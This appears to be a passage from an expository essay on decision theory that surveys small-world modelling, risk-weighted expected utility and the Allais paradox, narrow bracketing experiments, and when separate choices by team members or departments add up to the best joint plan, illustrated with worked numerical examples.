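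Gaifman and Liu try to reduce what people must imagine to apply Savage's theory. Savage needs, for every consequence, an act that yields it in every state, including one that yields a good six-egg omelet when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two such constant acts are enough, provided one is better than the other and the theory is limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes. They consider this restriction acceptable because real choices involve finitely many options and outcomes. They also remove Savage's requirement that the collection of events include the union of every infinite sequence of its events.

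Savage's test of a small world also needs only two prizes of different fixed worth, so a person who found such a pair could use it both to measure her utilities and to check her small world. But Gaifman and Liu assume the pair exists, and the main difficulty is finding one.

Some critics conclude that people should use a different kind of theory. One candidate is Conviction Narrative Theory, which holds that people facing deep uncertainty choose by telling themselves stories about the future that feel convincing. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) accuses its supporters of a double standard, because they fault probabilistic theories for failing on grand-world problems but praise their own for its handling of small-world ones. He argues that it is much less clear which theory is better when both are held to the same standard.

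Greco is right that a story also leaves things out, but some methods can leave out more than others. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, point out that formal analysis is so demanding that people can usually include only a few considerations, while a rule of thumb may take loose account of many. Even if every method left out equally much, Jones would still need to know whether to trust his own calculation.

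### When later discoveries leave a choice standing

Grant and Quiggin look for conditions under which someone who later becomes aware of more possibilities has no reason to regret an earlier choice. They describe the world as a list of statements that are true or false. Nature determines some, such as whether a hurricane makes landfall at Galveston, and the decision maker determines others, such as whether she buys flood insurance. She is aware of only part of the list. Grant and Quiggin ask when the best choice for that part is also part of the best plan for the whole list.

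Their first condition is about values. Let r be the utility of everything she has considered and s the utility of everything she has not. Total utility must have the form

U = r + s + k × r × s

for some constant k, with 1 + kr and 1 + ks always positive. The second condition is that the events she has considered are statistically independent of the ones she has not. The reason these conditions work is easier to see after multiplying by k and adding 1:

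1 + kU = (1 + kr) × (1 + ks)

Her choice affects only the first factor. Because the events are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, so whatever she has overlooked multiplies every option's score by the same positive number and cannot change their ranking. If k is 0, the two utilities add up, and she doesn't need independence.

The first condition holds for a person whose attitude to a given money gamble does not depend on how rich she is, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. For her, 1 − U shrinks by a fixed proportion with each extra dollar, and she wants to keep its average as low as possible. Suppose that 1 − U is 1 if nothing happens, that an uninsured flood would double it, and that the insurance premium would raise it by 15%. The chance of a flood is 1 in 10. She has not considered that her employer also has a 1 in 10 chance of closing,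 which would triple 1 − U.

| What she takes into account | No insurance | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Flood only | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Flood, and a closure independent of it | 1.32 | 1.38 |
| Flood, and a closure that happens exactly when it floods | 1.50 | 1.38 |

If her employer's closure is independent of the flood, it multiplies both figures by 1.2, and she is right to go without insurance. If the flood would also close her employer, she should buy insurance. The closure she has overlooked is equally probable in both cases, and only its timing differs.

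The condition on values can fail even when the events are independent. A packing manager who has never heard of volume pricing overlooks a transport cost that depends on which box she chooses. Because that cost doesn't belong wholly to either the part of the problem she considers or the rest, the formula does not apply. It also does not apply to people whose appetite for risk grows as they get richer.

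Grant and Quiggin extend the result to someone whose awareness grows in stages. If the conditions hold at each stage, she can look back at an earlier decision, set aside any information that has arrived since, and still think it was the best one to make. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so she may still think so even if they fail. They also refer to events she is unaware of, so she can't fully verify them. But she may have reason to think that whatever she has missed is unrelated to the decision, even if she can't list what it is.

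### Letting a larger model overrule a smaller one

In *Defeasible Decisions* (2013), a proposal from around 1989, Loui gives up the idea that a small model must match the full problem. Each analysis is an argument for an act, and an argument that takes more into account can defeat one that takes less. Loui reads Savage as saying that adding detail can never change the choice, because the person has already allowed for everything she left out, but Loui thinks such changes are "a fact of life".

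His example is the choice between renting an Alfa Romeo and renting an economy car worth 2. There is a 0.4 chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Counting only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−1) = 3.4

That is an argument for the Alfa. Loui then considers how his department chairman would react, which lowers the two values to 8 and −4:

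0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × (−4) = 0.8

The larger model favours the economy car, and its verdict replaces the earlier one.

Loui also needs a way to value combinations that nobody has assessed, and by default he adds the separate values. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the default for both is −70, but someone who judges the combination to be −60 can override that. In effect, he assumes that there is no coupling until someone reports it. This is practical when someone is in a position to notice the exception, but it offers little protection when the two values come from departments that do not talk to each other.

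A bigger model can also be less accurate than a smaller one. Suppose Loui next considered his colleagues' reaction and found that it raised the Alfa's value by 2 whether or not the department paid. The Alfa would be worth 2.8 and would win again. If he had stopped after considering the chairman, he would have done worse than if he had never considered the chairman. Loui accepts this risk because deciding how long to deliberate is itself a decision, and so is deciding how long to spend on that, so at some level "one has to take one's chances".

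Groups can have this difficulty even when none of their members do. In *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, Hild (2001) imagines directors considering whether to build a factory in Europe. Each director has a simple model that covers only building or not building, and a more detailed one that adds the exchange rate. Hild requires the two models to agree on the probabilities and expected utilities they share, so no director changes their ranking of the original options. He then examines a method of group choice that also counts hypothetical members, each with one director's probabilities and another's utilities. Hild proves that, under conditions such as respect for unanimous preferences, adding detail can reverse the group's choice endlessly. He reports similar instability for rules that pool probabilities and utilities separately, as an organisation does when one office forecasts events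 and another values outcomes.

Rules that combine each director's overall assessment of the options can avoid the reversals. But they let the group both maximise expected utility and respect unanimous preferences only if its members' probabilities or utilities are already very similar.

### What separate decisions reveal about joint beliefs

An outsider might study someone's choices in two small problems to learn whether the problems are connected. Qiu and Ahn (2021), in *Uncertainty from the small to the large*, model a person who faces two decision problems with different states and different prizes. An observer never sees her bet on a combination of events from both problems. Qiu and Ahn describe when she chooses as if she had one set of probabilities for the combined states and one utility for each pair of prizes. Her choices reveal that utility and her probabilities for each problem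 alone. The prizes determine whether her choices also reveal how she thinks the two sets of events are correlated.

Suppose she wins a tent if event A happens and a sleeping bag if event B happens, and she thinks each has a probability of 0.5. Either item alone is worth 2 to her. If both together are worth 4, the pair of bets is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, however likely A and B are to happen together. Her valuation therefore tells the observer nothing about the correlation. Now suppose that the two together are worth 10, because a camper needs both. The pair of bets is worth

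2 + 6 × P(A and B)

which ranges from 2 if the events never coincide to 5 if they always do. If she values the bets at 3.5, she must think that the chance of both is 0.25, which is what it would be if the events were independent. Qiu and Ahn show that any such complementarity between the prizes is enough to determine her joint probabilities exactly.

So the observer fails to learn the correlation only when it makes no difference to the value of these bets. Years of choices between unrelated prizes would not show what the person believes about A and B together, but that belief would matter once she was offered two prizes that work better together. The method also recovers the person's beliefs, which may be wrong. If she has never noticed that one storm could cause both events, she may choose as if they were independent, and beliefs inferred from even a perfect record of her choices would contain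 the same mistake.

### Looking for what would change the comparison

None of these approaches certifies that a small problem is faithful, but someone choosing between two options only needs to know whether anything she has left out would change the difference in value between them by enough to reverse her choice. In Loui's first model, the Alfa is worth 1.4 more than the economy car. The chairman's reaction lowers the Alfa's value by 2 if the department pays and by 3 if it does not, a weighted average of 2.6, which is enough to reverse the choice. If the chairman disliked all rented cars equally, his reaction would not change the difference, and Loui could have left it out.

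An omitted event with probability p that changes the difference by d shifts the lead by p × d. To overturn a lead of 1.4, an event with a 10% chance would have to change the difference by more than 14, and one with a 50% chance by more than 2.8. A close decision therefore deserves a longer search for omitted events than a lopsided one. The flood example suggests looking first for events that tend to happen together with those already in the model, and the packing manager's case suggests looking for costs that depend on the choice itself. Hild's factory suggests looking for new options too, since the directors can consider hedging against the exchange rate only once their model includes it.

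A person can also be unclear about what she values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) shows that pausing to refine one's values before choosing has positive expected utility under quite general conditions. In practice, pausing takes time, so it makes most sense when clarifying one's values could plausibly change the choice.

The bulky box saves the packing manager 3 per parcel. A fuel surcharge of 2 on every parcel would not change her choice, however likely it was. Volume pricing would add 5 to the cost of the bulky box relative to the compact one, so she should switch if she thinks it is more than 60% likely. If volume pricing has never occurred to her, she can still ask the transport department whether any of its costs depend on the box.

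## Grouping outcomes and deciding one gamble at a time

Jones could merge light rain and heavy rain into one outcome without changing his expected utility. Under some other decision rules, the result depends on how a person groups the outcomes. Many people simplify more drastically by judging each gamble as if it were the only one they faced.

### Why expected utility survives grouping

Suppose two outcomes have probabilities p and q and utilities u and v. As a group they happen with probability p + q, and their average utility when one of them happens is (pu + qv) / (p + q). The group therefore contributes

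(p + q) × (pu + qv) / (p + q) = pu + qv

which is exactly what the two outcomes contributed separately. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, call this property partition invariance. If a gamble yields utilities of 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, its expected utility is 1. Merging the two lower outcomes gives a 2/3 chance of 0.5 and a 1/3 chance of 2, which again comes to 1.

As with Jones's rain ticket, the average must include only the cases in which the outcome occurs. If it does, people can divide the work. For example, an engineer can study a thousand ways a project might turn out and report only the average, and a manager can choose among projects just as well without seeing the individual cases.

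### A rule that depends on the grouping

Under expected utility, a person can express a dislike of risk only through her utilities, for example by valuing a second million less than the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that she may also reasonably give extra weight to how things go if they go badly. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement on it in turn. If the utilities from worst to best are u1, u2, u3 and so on, then

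REU = u1 + r(P2) × (u2 − u1) + r(P3) × (u3 − u2) + …

where P2 is the probability of getting at least u2, P3 the probability of getting at least u3, and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's running example is r(p) = p², for which a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%.

Take a prize X that turns out to be worth 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. With r(p) = p²,

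REU(X) = 0.8 + 0.5² × 0.4 = 0.9

Now a coin decides whether the person gets X or something worth exactly 0.9. If she replaces X by its own value, both sides of the coin are worth 0.9, so the flip seems to be worth 0.9 too. Listing all the outcomes gives a 1/4 chance of 0.8, a 1/2 chance of 0.9 and a 1/4 chance of 1.2:

REU(flip) = 0.8 + 0.75² × 0.1 + 0.25² × 0.3 = 0.875

If she can take a sure 0.89 instead of flipping the coin, the flip is the better choice by the short calculation but the worse one by the full calculation. Under expected utility, X is worth 1 and the flip is worth 0.95 by either calculation.

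The lost 0.025 comes from the best outcome. In X alone, 1.2 has a weight of 0.5² = 1/4. When the chance of getting X is halved, 1.2 has a probability of 1/4 and a weight of (1/4)² = 1/16, rather than the 1/8 that halving its original weight would give. The missing 1/16 of weight moves down to 0.8, and 1/16 × (1.2 − 0.8) = 0.025. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) describes an outcome's weight as depending on the probability of getting something strictly better as well as on its own probability. An adviser who studies X alone doesn't know about the coin or the alternative prize, so no single figure she reports will be right for every gamble that contains X.

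In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that a gamble inside a larger gamble has no fixed utility under REU. A person therefore needs to know more before deciding, but Buchak counts this as a merit because the person ultimately cares about the final outcomes. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has objected that followers of REU lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak grants that this is a drawback but denies that it makes them irrational. The drawback is considerable for anyone who has to delegate.

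### The Allais paradox with the rest of life included

The best-known argument for a rule like REU comes from Allais, who had shown that Savage was inconsistent. The argument concerns two choices, one between gambles A and B and one between gambles C and D.

| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million | REU, money as final | REU, rest of life uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0.887 |
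| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.9901 | 0.900 |
| C | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.02 | −0.073 |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.0121 | −0.079 |

Most people prefer A to B and C to D, but these preferences together are inconsistent with expected utility. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring C to D requires the reverse. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for $0, $1 million and $5 million, and r(p) = p², REU ranks A above B and C above D, as the first REU column shows.

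That column treats a million dollars as a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg point out that the winner may still fall ill, lose the money in a crash or be sued for it. Because REU gives different answers for different groupings, the winner has to apply it to her whole life, including all those possibilities. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replaced each amount of money with a bell curve centred on its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In the last column of the table, which gives the results, C is still better than D, but B is now better than A, because A's attraction was its certainty and it isn't certain in the larger problem. REU therefore ranks the gambles just as expected utility does.

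Thoma and Weisberg also looked for versions of the model that would restore the popular pattern. Making the person more cautious by raising the exponent in r(p) = p² did not help, because D overtook C before A overtook B. Narrowing the bell curves to a standard deviation of 0.1 worked with an exponent of 2.05, but this requires her to be almost certain that life with the million will turn out better than the life she expected without it. The required caution is also severe, since even with an exponent of 2, someone who values each dollar equally would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $299.

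The first of Buchak's two replies is that the model has the wrong shape. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so its curve should have a high peak and a long tail to the left, while the curve for winning nothing should have a tail to the right. Buchak also lowers the utility of $5 million from 2 to 1.3, since most people would not value it at twice $1 million. With these changes, r(p) = p² gives the popular pattern at a spread that Buchak puts at 0.17. But skewing a bell curve also narrows it, and the standard deviation in the revised model is only about 0.106. The chance that the million leaves someone no better off than she expected to be without it is then roughly one in three million, which is far too small for anyone who can fall seriously ill.

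The other reply is that Allais's question is a thought experiment, like a trolley problem, so people are right to ignore whatever it leaves out. On this view, REU captures a sensible way of reasoning about the small problem taken alone. Buchak adds that if people really face the larger problem, they are misapplying that reasoning. This defends REU as an account of what rational people may care about, but it doesn't much help someone who is actually offered a million and has the rest of her life to consider.

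Thoma and Weisberg note that, by Buchak's own account, followers of REU and of expected utility make nearly the same choices in the grand world under plausible assumptions. Expected utility also gives the same answer in the small problem as in the grand-world one. So even someone who accepts REU but has time only for the small problem would usually do better to calculate expected utility.

### When a non-linear rule is right in a small problem

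Conversely, a person who maximises expected utility over her life as a whole may be right to use another rule for one part of it. Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, show that Savage's axioms support maximising expected utility within a small world only if the lotteries in different small worlds are statistically independent. Without independence, the best local rule may be non-linear, so doubling the probability of a prize need not double the value of the chance. Several rules that economists had proposed as alternatives to expected utility are special cases, including one that allows for elation and disappointment and one that scores a gamble by its mean and variance.

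An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a prize is worth 2 to someone in the worst possible economy and 0 in the best, and its worth falls evenly in between, so it averages 1. Suppose also that every bet she is offered pays off when the economy is good. A bet with a 50% chance pays in the better half of cases, where the prize is worth 0.5 on average, and a bet with a 10% chance pays in the best tenth, where it is worth 0.1. In general a bet with probability p pays a prize worth p, so

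expected utility of the bet = p × p = p²

She multiplies probabilities by utilities in the ordinary way, but she takes into account more than the odds and the prize. An observer who recorded only those two things would conclude that she squares her probabilities, as in Buchak's example. The 50% bet here is worth 0.25, so valuing it at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 would repeat Jones's mistake with the rain ticket.

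Her rule works only when the correlation behind it holds. If someone offers her the same prize on the toss of a fair coin, that bet is worth 0.5, and squaring the probability would make her undervalue it by half. A department can make the same mistake when it learns a cautious rule of thumb in one market and applies it in another where the risks are unrelated to the rest of the business.

### Two choices that look sensible apart

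Narrow bracketing is the habit of judging each choice alone, without trying to allow for the rest of one's life as the people considered so far do. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 150 respondents to examine two decisions together and then answer both. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

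In the first decision, 84% took the sure gain, and in the second, 87% took the gamble. Both decisions counted, so only their combined outcome matters.

| Pair of choices | 25% chance | 75% chance | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | Gain $240 | Lose $760 | 73% |
| Risky gain and sure loss | Gain $250 | Lose $750 | 3% |

The less popular pair has the same odds, but each outcome is $10 better. Decision theorists say it dominates the other pair, and anybody who prefers more money to less should choose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined outcomes of each pair, all of them chose the better pair.

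The $10 is lost because people treat the same risk differently in the two decisions. The risky gain is worth $250 on average, so taking the sure $240 means paying $10 to avoid the risk. The risky loss is the same gamble with every outcome lowered by $1,000. Most respondents paid to avoid the risk in the first decision but accepted it in the second, where avoiding it would have cost nothing because both options lose $750 on average. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by a tendency to avoid risk when thinking about gains and to seek it when thinking about losses. That tendency need not be a mistake in a single choice, but the respondents applied it separately to two decisions whose outcomes are added together.

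### How common the habit is

In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in London with 190 people, mostly students. They used pounds and reduced the amounts to a hundredth of the originals. They told participants a day ahead to expect a £22 fee, so that a loss would feel like losing money they already had. They also put the original dollar amounts and some new gambles to a representative sample of Americans, with no real money at stake. Some groups saw two separate decisions, and others saw the four possible combinations with the totals added up.

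| Experiment | Dominated pair chosen when decisions were separate | Dominated pair chosen when totals were shown |
|---|---|---|
| London, small real stakes | 28% | 0% |
| US survey, original gambles | 66% | 6% |
| US survey, gambles with $500 and $600 | 50% | 29% |
| US survey, gambles with less round amounts | 40% | 3% |

Paying people made little difference, since 34% of a London group chose the dominated pair when the same small stakes were imaginary. The share rose to 54% when the imaginary stakes were a hundred times larger. Mathematical skill made no significant difference in the survey, which suggests that difficulty with the addition isn't why people choose the dominated pair.

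The third row is odd because 29% of respondents preferred equal chances of losing $1,000 or nothing to equal chances of losing $1,000 or winning $100, even though they were shown the totals. Narrow bracketing can't explain that, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. Some of the 50% in the same row presumably made the same error.

The share who chose the dominated pair is a poor count of narrow bracketers, because many of them will not choose that pair in these particular gambles. Someone who likes risk will gamble both times, as 40% of the paid London group did, whether or not she combines the decisions. Rabin and Weizsäcker's statistical model estimates that 89% of people are narrow bracketers, but it assumes that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Their rougher calculation, which allows attitudes to differ in any way, used two survey groups that had the same options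 in different arrangements. It showed that people who combined their decisions and preferred more money to less could account for at most 33% of the choices.

Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested more directly whether people judge each decision alone. Earlier experiments could show that people failed to combine their decisions, but people can fail to do so without judging each one alone. Ellis and Freeman put the same part into several larger decisions and chose the parts so that different larger decisions offered some of the same totals. Someone who brackets narrowly should treat a part the same way whatever comes with it, while someone who brackets broadly should choose consistently among totals. The tasks involved investing under risk, dividing money between people, and shopping for fictitious goods.

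The shopping task is useful because the experimenters set the value of the goods, so participants' tastes can't explain odd choices. In a made-up example, a participant earns the number of apples she buys multiplied by the number of oranges, and has 4 coins to spend in each of two shops. Apples cost 1 coin and oranges 2 in the first shop, and the prices are reversed in the second. If she maximizes the product in each shop separately, she buys 2 apples and 1 orange in the first and 1 apple and 2 oranges in the second, and earns 3 × 3 = 9. If she buys only apples in the first shop and only oranges in the second, she earns 4 × 4 = 16.

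Across the three experiments, 40–43% of participants fitted narrow bracketing and 0–16% fitted broad bracketing. At least two in five fitted neither, but some of these came close to one pattern or the other. After adjusting for how much behaviour each model could accommodate, Ellis and Freeman found that narrow bracketing best described 74% of participants. In an earlier draft, they suggested that narrow bracketing is a shortcut, since few people seemed to give the other decisions partial weight. Their experiments can't show whether people take the shortcut knowingly or never notice that the parts interact.

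Some behaviour that looks like narrow bracketing may be reasonable. A person who suffers from each piece of bad news about her savings has reason to care about small losses as they arrive, even if they hardly affect her wealth. Rabin and Weizsäcker accept this but point out that it does not justify the choices in their experiments, where all the gambles were settled at the same time. They did not study how often people face such pairs of gambles outside the experiments.

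### Which preferences escape the trap

Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved a theorem about who is vulnerable. It uses the risk premium, which is the average value of a gamble minus the sure amount a person would accept in its place. Suppose a person would pay up to 30 to avoid a particular risk when it comes with gains, but only up to 10 when it comes with losses. Someone offers to remove the risk for 25 in the first case and for 15 in the second. Judging each offer alone, she accepts the first and refuses the second, so she pays 25 and keeps one of the two risks. The reverse choices would have left her with the same risk for 15.

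One can build such a trap whenever adding a fixed amount to all the outcomes of some gamble changes a person's risk premium for it. Among people who maximise expected utility, the only ones who escape are those with constant absolute risk aversion, whose utility for an amount of money x has the form

v(x) = a − b × e^(−rx)

or, in the limiting case, is a straight line. As in the flood-insurance example, an independent risk elsewhere does not change how such a person ranks her options, so she can judge independent gambles one at a time and never choose a dominated pair.

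Most people do not have such preferences, since they usually become more willing to take a given risk as they grow richer. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate from the survey answers that a typical respondent could be led to give up about $183 in one pair of choices with amounts between a loss of $1,550 and a gain of $2,500. Even someone who pays some attention to the total will choose a worse combination than she could have had in some pair of gambles, if she brackets even slightly narrowly and her preferences are outside the exponential family. *Narrow Bracketing in Effort Choices* extends the theorem beyond money by proving that bracketing makes no difference to any choice exactly when the value of two bundles together is the sum of their separate values.

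Comparing every combination of choices would solve the problem completely, but ten yes-or-no decisions already have 1,024 combinations. For independent risks, an organisation can instead set one price for removing a given risk and have every department use it. In Tversky and Kahneman's problem, no single price would allow someone both to take the sure gain, which means paying $10 to avoid the risk, and to refuse the sure loss, which means turning down a free chance to avoid the same risk.

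A common price does not help when the risks are related. Suppose one division of a company gains 100 if the dollar rises and loses 100 if it falls, while another division has the opposite position. Each considers its own risk and pays 5 to insure against it. Both divisions have followed the same rule, but the company has spent 10 to insure against risks that already cancelled out.

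## When separate best choices add up to the best whole

The company bought insurance twice because its total risk was smaller than the sum of its divisions' risks. Separate choices are safest when the whole really is the sum of its parts. Suppose one person chooses a, another chooses b, and the overall payoff is

V(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)

Changing a changes V by exactly as much as it changes f, whatever b is. The person who chooses a can therefore maximise f without knowing anything about b. Economists call such an objective additively separable.

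The argument also requires that neither choice limit the other. Heng's agents shared one allowance of command runs, so each run one agent used left one fewer for the others. Their separate best choices could therefore fail to produce the best overall result, even if the value of the work were simply the sum of its parts.

If V rises whenever f or g rises, maximising each of them maximises V, even if V is not their sum. This is less dependable under uncertainty, which is why Grant and Quiggin needed independence as well as a suitable formula.

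### Two changes to the same machine

Ana and Ben each look after part of a machine, and each has thought of a change. The table shows how the changes affect the machine's output.

| | Ben leaves his part alone | Ben makes his change |
|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves her part alone | 0 | +3 |
| Ana makes her change | +3 | −4 |

Each of them tests a change on the machine as it stands, finds a gain of 3, and adopts it. Together the changes lose 4. If the effects were additive, the two would have gained 6. The difference is the interaction between them:

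V(both) − V(Ana only) − V(Ben only) + V(neither) = −4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −10

The interaction is zero whenever V is a sum of separate parts. Ana and Ben could have avoided the loss by taking turns. Once Ana's change was in place, Ben would have found that his would take the output from +3 to −4, and he would have dropped it.

Taking turns does not always help. Suppose Ana and Ben maintain two modules of a program that exchange data in an old format. A new format is better, but only if both modules use it.

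| | Ben's module unchanged | Ben's module changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's module unchanged | 5 | 0 |
| Ana's module changed | 0 | 8 |

Whoever changes their module first sees the score fall from 5 to 0 and undoes the change. The interaction is 8 − 0 − 0 + 5 = 13, and neither will discover it by testing one module at a time. Testing all four combinations would reveal it, but testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of changes grows.

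### When nobody can improve the plan alone

The unchanged modules are a person-by-person optimum, a joint plan that no member can improve by changing only their own part. A team optimum is the best of all joint plans. Every team optimum is also a person-by-person optimum, since otherwise a member could improve it, but not every person-by-person optimum is a team optimum, as the modules show. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems* that a person-by-person optimum is what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium among players with the same payoff.

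Radner proved in 1962 that when the payoff is concave and differentiable, choices that are each best given the others are also best together. A differentiable payoff has no kinks, and a concave one has no separate peaks, because a straight line between any two points on its surface never rises above the surface.

Suppose two departments advertise to overlapping groups of customers for a and b hours, and the company earns

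V = 6a + 6b − a² − b² − ab

The last term is the overlap, so the departments are coupled. If each assumes that the other will do nothing, each chooses 3 hours, and V is 9. If they then take turns, each choosing its best response to the other, the first cuts its hours to 1.5, the second cuts its hours to 2.25, and the first then raises its hours to 1.875. As they continue, each approaches 2 hours, where V is 12 and neither can raise it alone. By Radner's theorem, they can't raise it together either.

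At this point, V has zero slope when only a or only b changes. Because V is differentiable, its slope in any diagonal direction is a weighted sum of those two slopes, so it is also zero. The tangent plane here is therefore level, and because V is concave, it never rises above that plane. So V is no higher anywhere else. This argument does not apply to Ana and Ben's modules, which have no settings between "unchanged" and "changed".

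Radner's theorem also applies when people know different things. Suppose the 6 in front of a is instead 8 when demand is high and 4 when it is low, with equal probability, and only the first department can observe demand. The plan is now a pair of rules, one for each department. Suppose the first department advertises for 3 hours when demand is high and 1 hour when it is low, and the second always advertises for 2 hours. Neither can raise expected earnings by changing only its own rule, so by the theorem no other pair of rules using the same information can do better. Expected earnings are 13, compared with 12 if both always advertise for 2 hours.

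*Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) gives the remaining conditions in terms of costs, so "convex" replaces "concave". The best achievable expected cost must not be infinitely low, and the expected cost must remain finite close to the plan. Krainak and co-authors relaxed the second condition because it ruled out some useful applications. The team must also be static, meaning that no member's information depends on what another member does. If the second department learned about demand by watching how much the first one advertised, the first would have to consider what its advertising revealed as well as what it sold.

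*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) extends the theorem to costs that are convex only after averaging over whatever the members could not learn even by pooling their information. For instance, a cost of w × a² is not convex when w is −1. If w is equally likely to be −1 or 3 and nobody has any information about it, the average cost is a², which is convex.

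In very large teams, however, person-by-person optimality may be weak evidence that the whole plan is good. If the payoff is an average over a million people, one person's change usually moves it by about a millionth. Sanjari and Yüksel note that in a team with infinitely many members, changing the rules of any finite number of members need not affect the average at all. A terrible plan can therefore be one that no single member can improve.

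### Why kinks matter

Suppose the warehouse can pack a share x of the day's parcels and carry a share y. It delivers the smaller share, so the payoff is min(x, y), with x and y between 0 and 1. This payoff is concave, but it has a kink along the line x = y.

If both shares are 0.3, extra packing capacity adds no deliveries because the trucks are full, and extra trucks add none because there are no more packed parcels. Reducing either one reduces deliveries. The plan is therefore a person-by-person optimum, as is every other plan with x = y, including x = y = 0. Only x = y = 1 is a team optimum. The slope is zero when either x or y rises alone, but 1 when both rise together. A differentiable function could not have this combination of slopes.

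In this example the packing manager could add capacity at no loss, and the transport manager would then have a reason to follow. This no longer works if capacity costs something. If each unit of x or y costs 0.2, adding 0.1 to one of them loses 0.02, while adding 0.1 to both gains 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar example by the mathematician Warga, in which a computer minimises |x − y| − min(x, y) by adjusting one variable at a time. It stops as soon as x equals y, although the value would keep falling if both rose together. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) attributes such failures to kinks, where each variable may have a generalised slope of zero even though no generalised slope is zero for all the variables at once.

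Kinks are harmless when each one involves only one person's choice. The cost |x| + 2|y| has kinks where x or y is zero, but two people who minimise it separately will both choose zero, which is the best joint plan. When Shi and colleagues rotate this surface by 45 degrees, separate minimisation gets stuck at points away from the minimum, though it still works after a rotation of 18 degrees. Rotation keeps the surface's shape but changes which combinations of movements a single variable controls. Whether separate choices are safe can therefore depend on how one divides the problem. If one manager set packing and transport capacity together, the warehouse's kink would cause no trouble.

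Another approach is to calculate the whole plan at once. *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* does this for an example whose payoff graph consists of flat faces that meet at kinks. People can still carry out their parts separately, but only after somebody has solved the joint problem.

### Prices as corrections

Radner's theorem applies to people who judge their own choices by the overall payoff. Departments with local objectives need another reason to consider the overall payoff, and a price can provide one.

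A design unit and a repair unit share a specialist who has 10 hours available. The design unit earns 8√a from a hours of her time, and the repair unit earns 6√b from b hours. The overall objective is the sum of these, but the 10 hours are a shared constraint. If time is free, each unit wants all of it. The joint best plan gives the last bit of time the same value in either use:

4/√a = 3/√b

With a + b = 10, this gives a = 6.4 and b = 3.6. One more hour is then worth about 1.58 in either unit, and total earnings are about 31.62.

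Now suppose the company charges each unit p for every hour. The design unit maximises 8√a − pa, so it asks for 16/p² hours, and the repair unit asks for 9/p². At a price of 1 they ask for 25 hours in total, and at a price of 2 they ask for 6.25. At about 1.58 they ask for 6.4 and 3.6 hours, which is the best joint plan. The company can find this price by raising the price when the units ask for too many hours and lowering it when they ask for too few. Neither unit needs to know how the other earns its money, because the price already reflects what an hour is worth to the other unit.

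Whenever a price of this kind exists, it leads to the highest total earnings possible with 10 hours. Each unit chooses the plan that earns the most after paying for its hours, so the total after payment is also as high as possible. Any other combination of plans that uses 10 hours would require the same total payment, so it cannot earn more before payment.

However, a suitable price may not exist. Suppose the design unit's only job takes 6 hours and earns 12, while the repair unit's only job takes all 10 available hours and earns 15. The company should choose the repair job. But the design unit will pay up to 2 an hour and the repair unit only up to 1.5, so at any price the repair unit will accept, both units will want the time. The four hours left over from the design job have no other use, and an hourly price can't reflect that.

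Increasing returns cause a similar problem. Suppose the design unit earns a² from a hours and the repair unit earns 36√b from b hours. The best split of 10 hours is 9 for design and 1 for repairs, which earns 81 + 36 = 117. One more hour is then worth about 18 in either unit. If the company charges 18 an hour, the design unit would pay 162 for 9 hours that earn it 81, so it asks for none. It asks for hours only when the price falls to 10, and then it wants all 10, while the repair unit wants at least 3.24. No price produces the best split, but the company can still reach it by assigning the hours directly if it knows what both units can earn.

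Prices can also correct for harm that one unit does to another. Xu, Bai and colleagues studied shippers who belong to one carrier and share a road network. In an invented case, two shippers each have 6 tonnes to move. The cost per tonne on the main road equals the number of tonnes on it, while on a side road it is always 9. If each shipper minimises its own cost, it sends 3 tonnes by the main road, and together they pay 90. They would pay only 87.75 if each sent 2.25 tonnes that way. A toll of 2.25 per tonne on the main road leads them to do so, because it equals the cost that each extra tonne from one shipper adds to the other's 2.25 tonnes.

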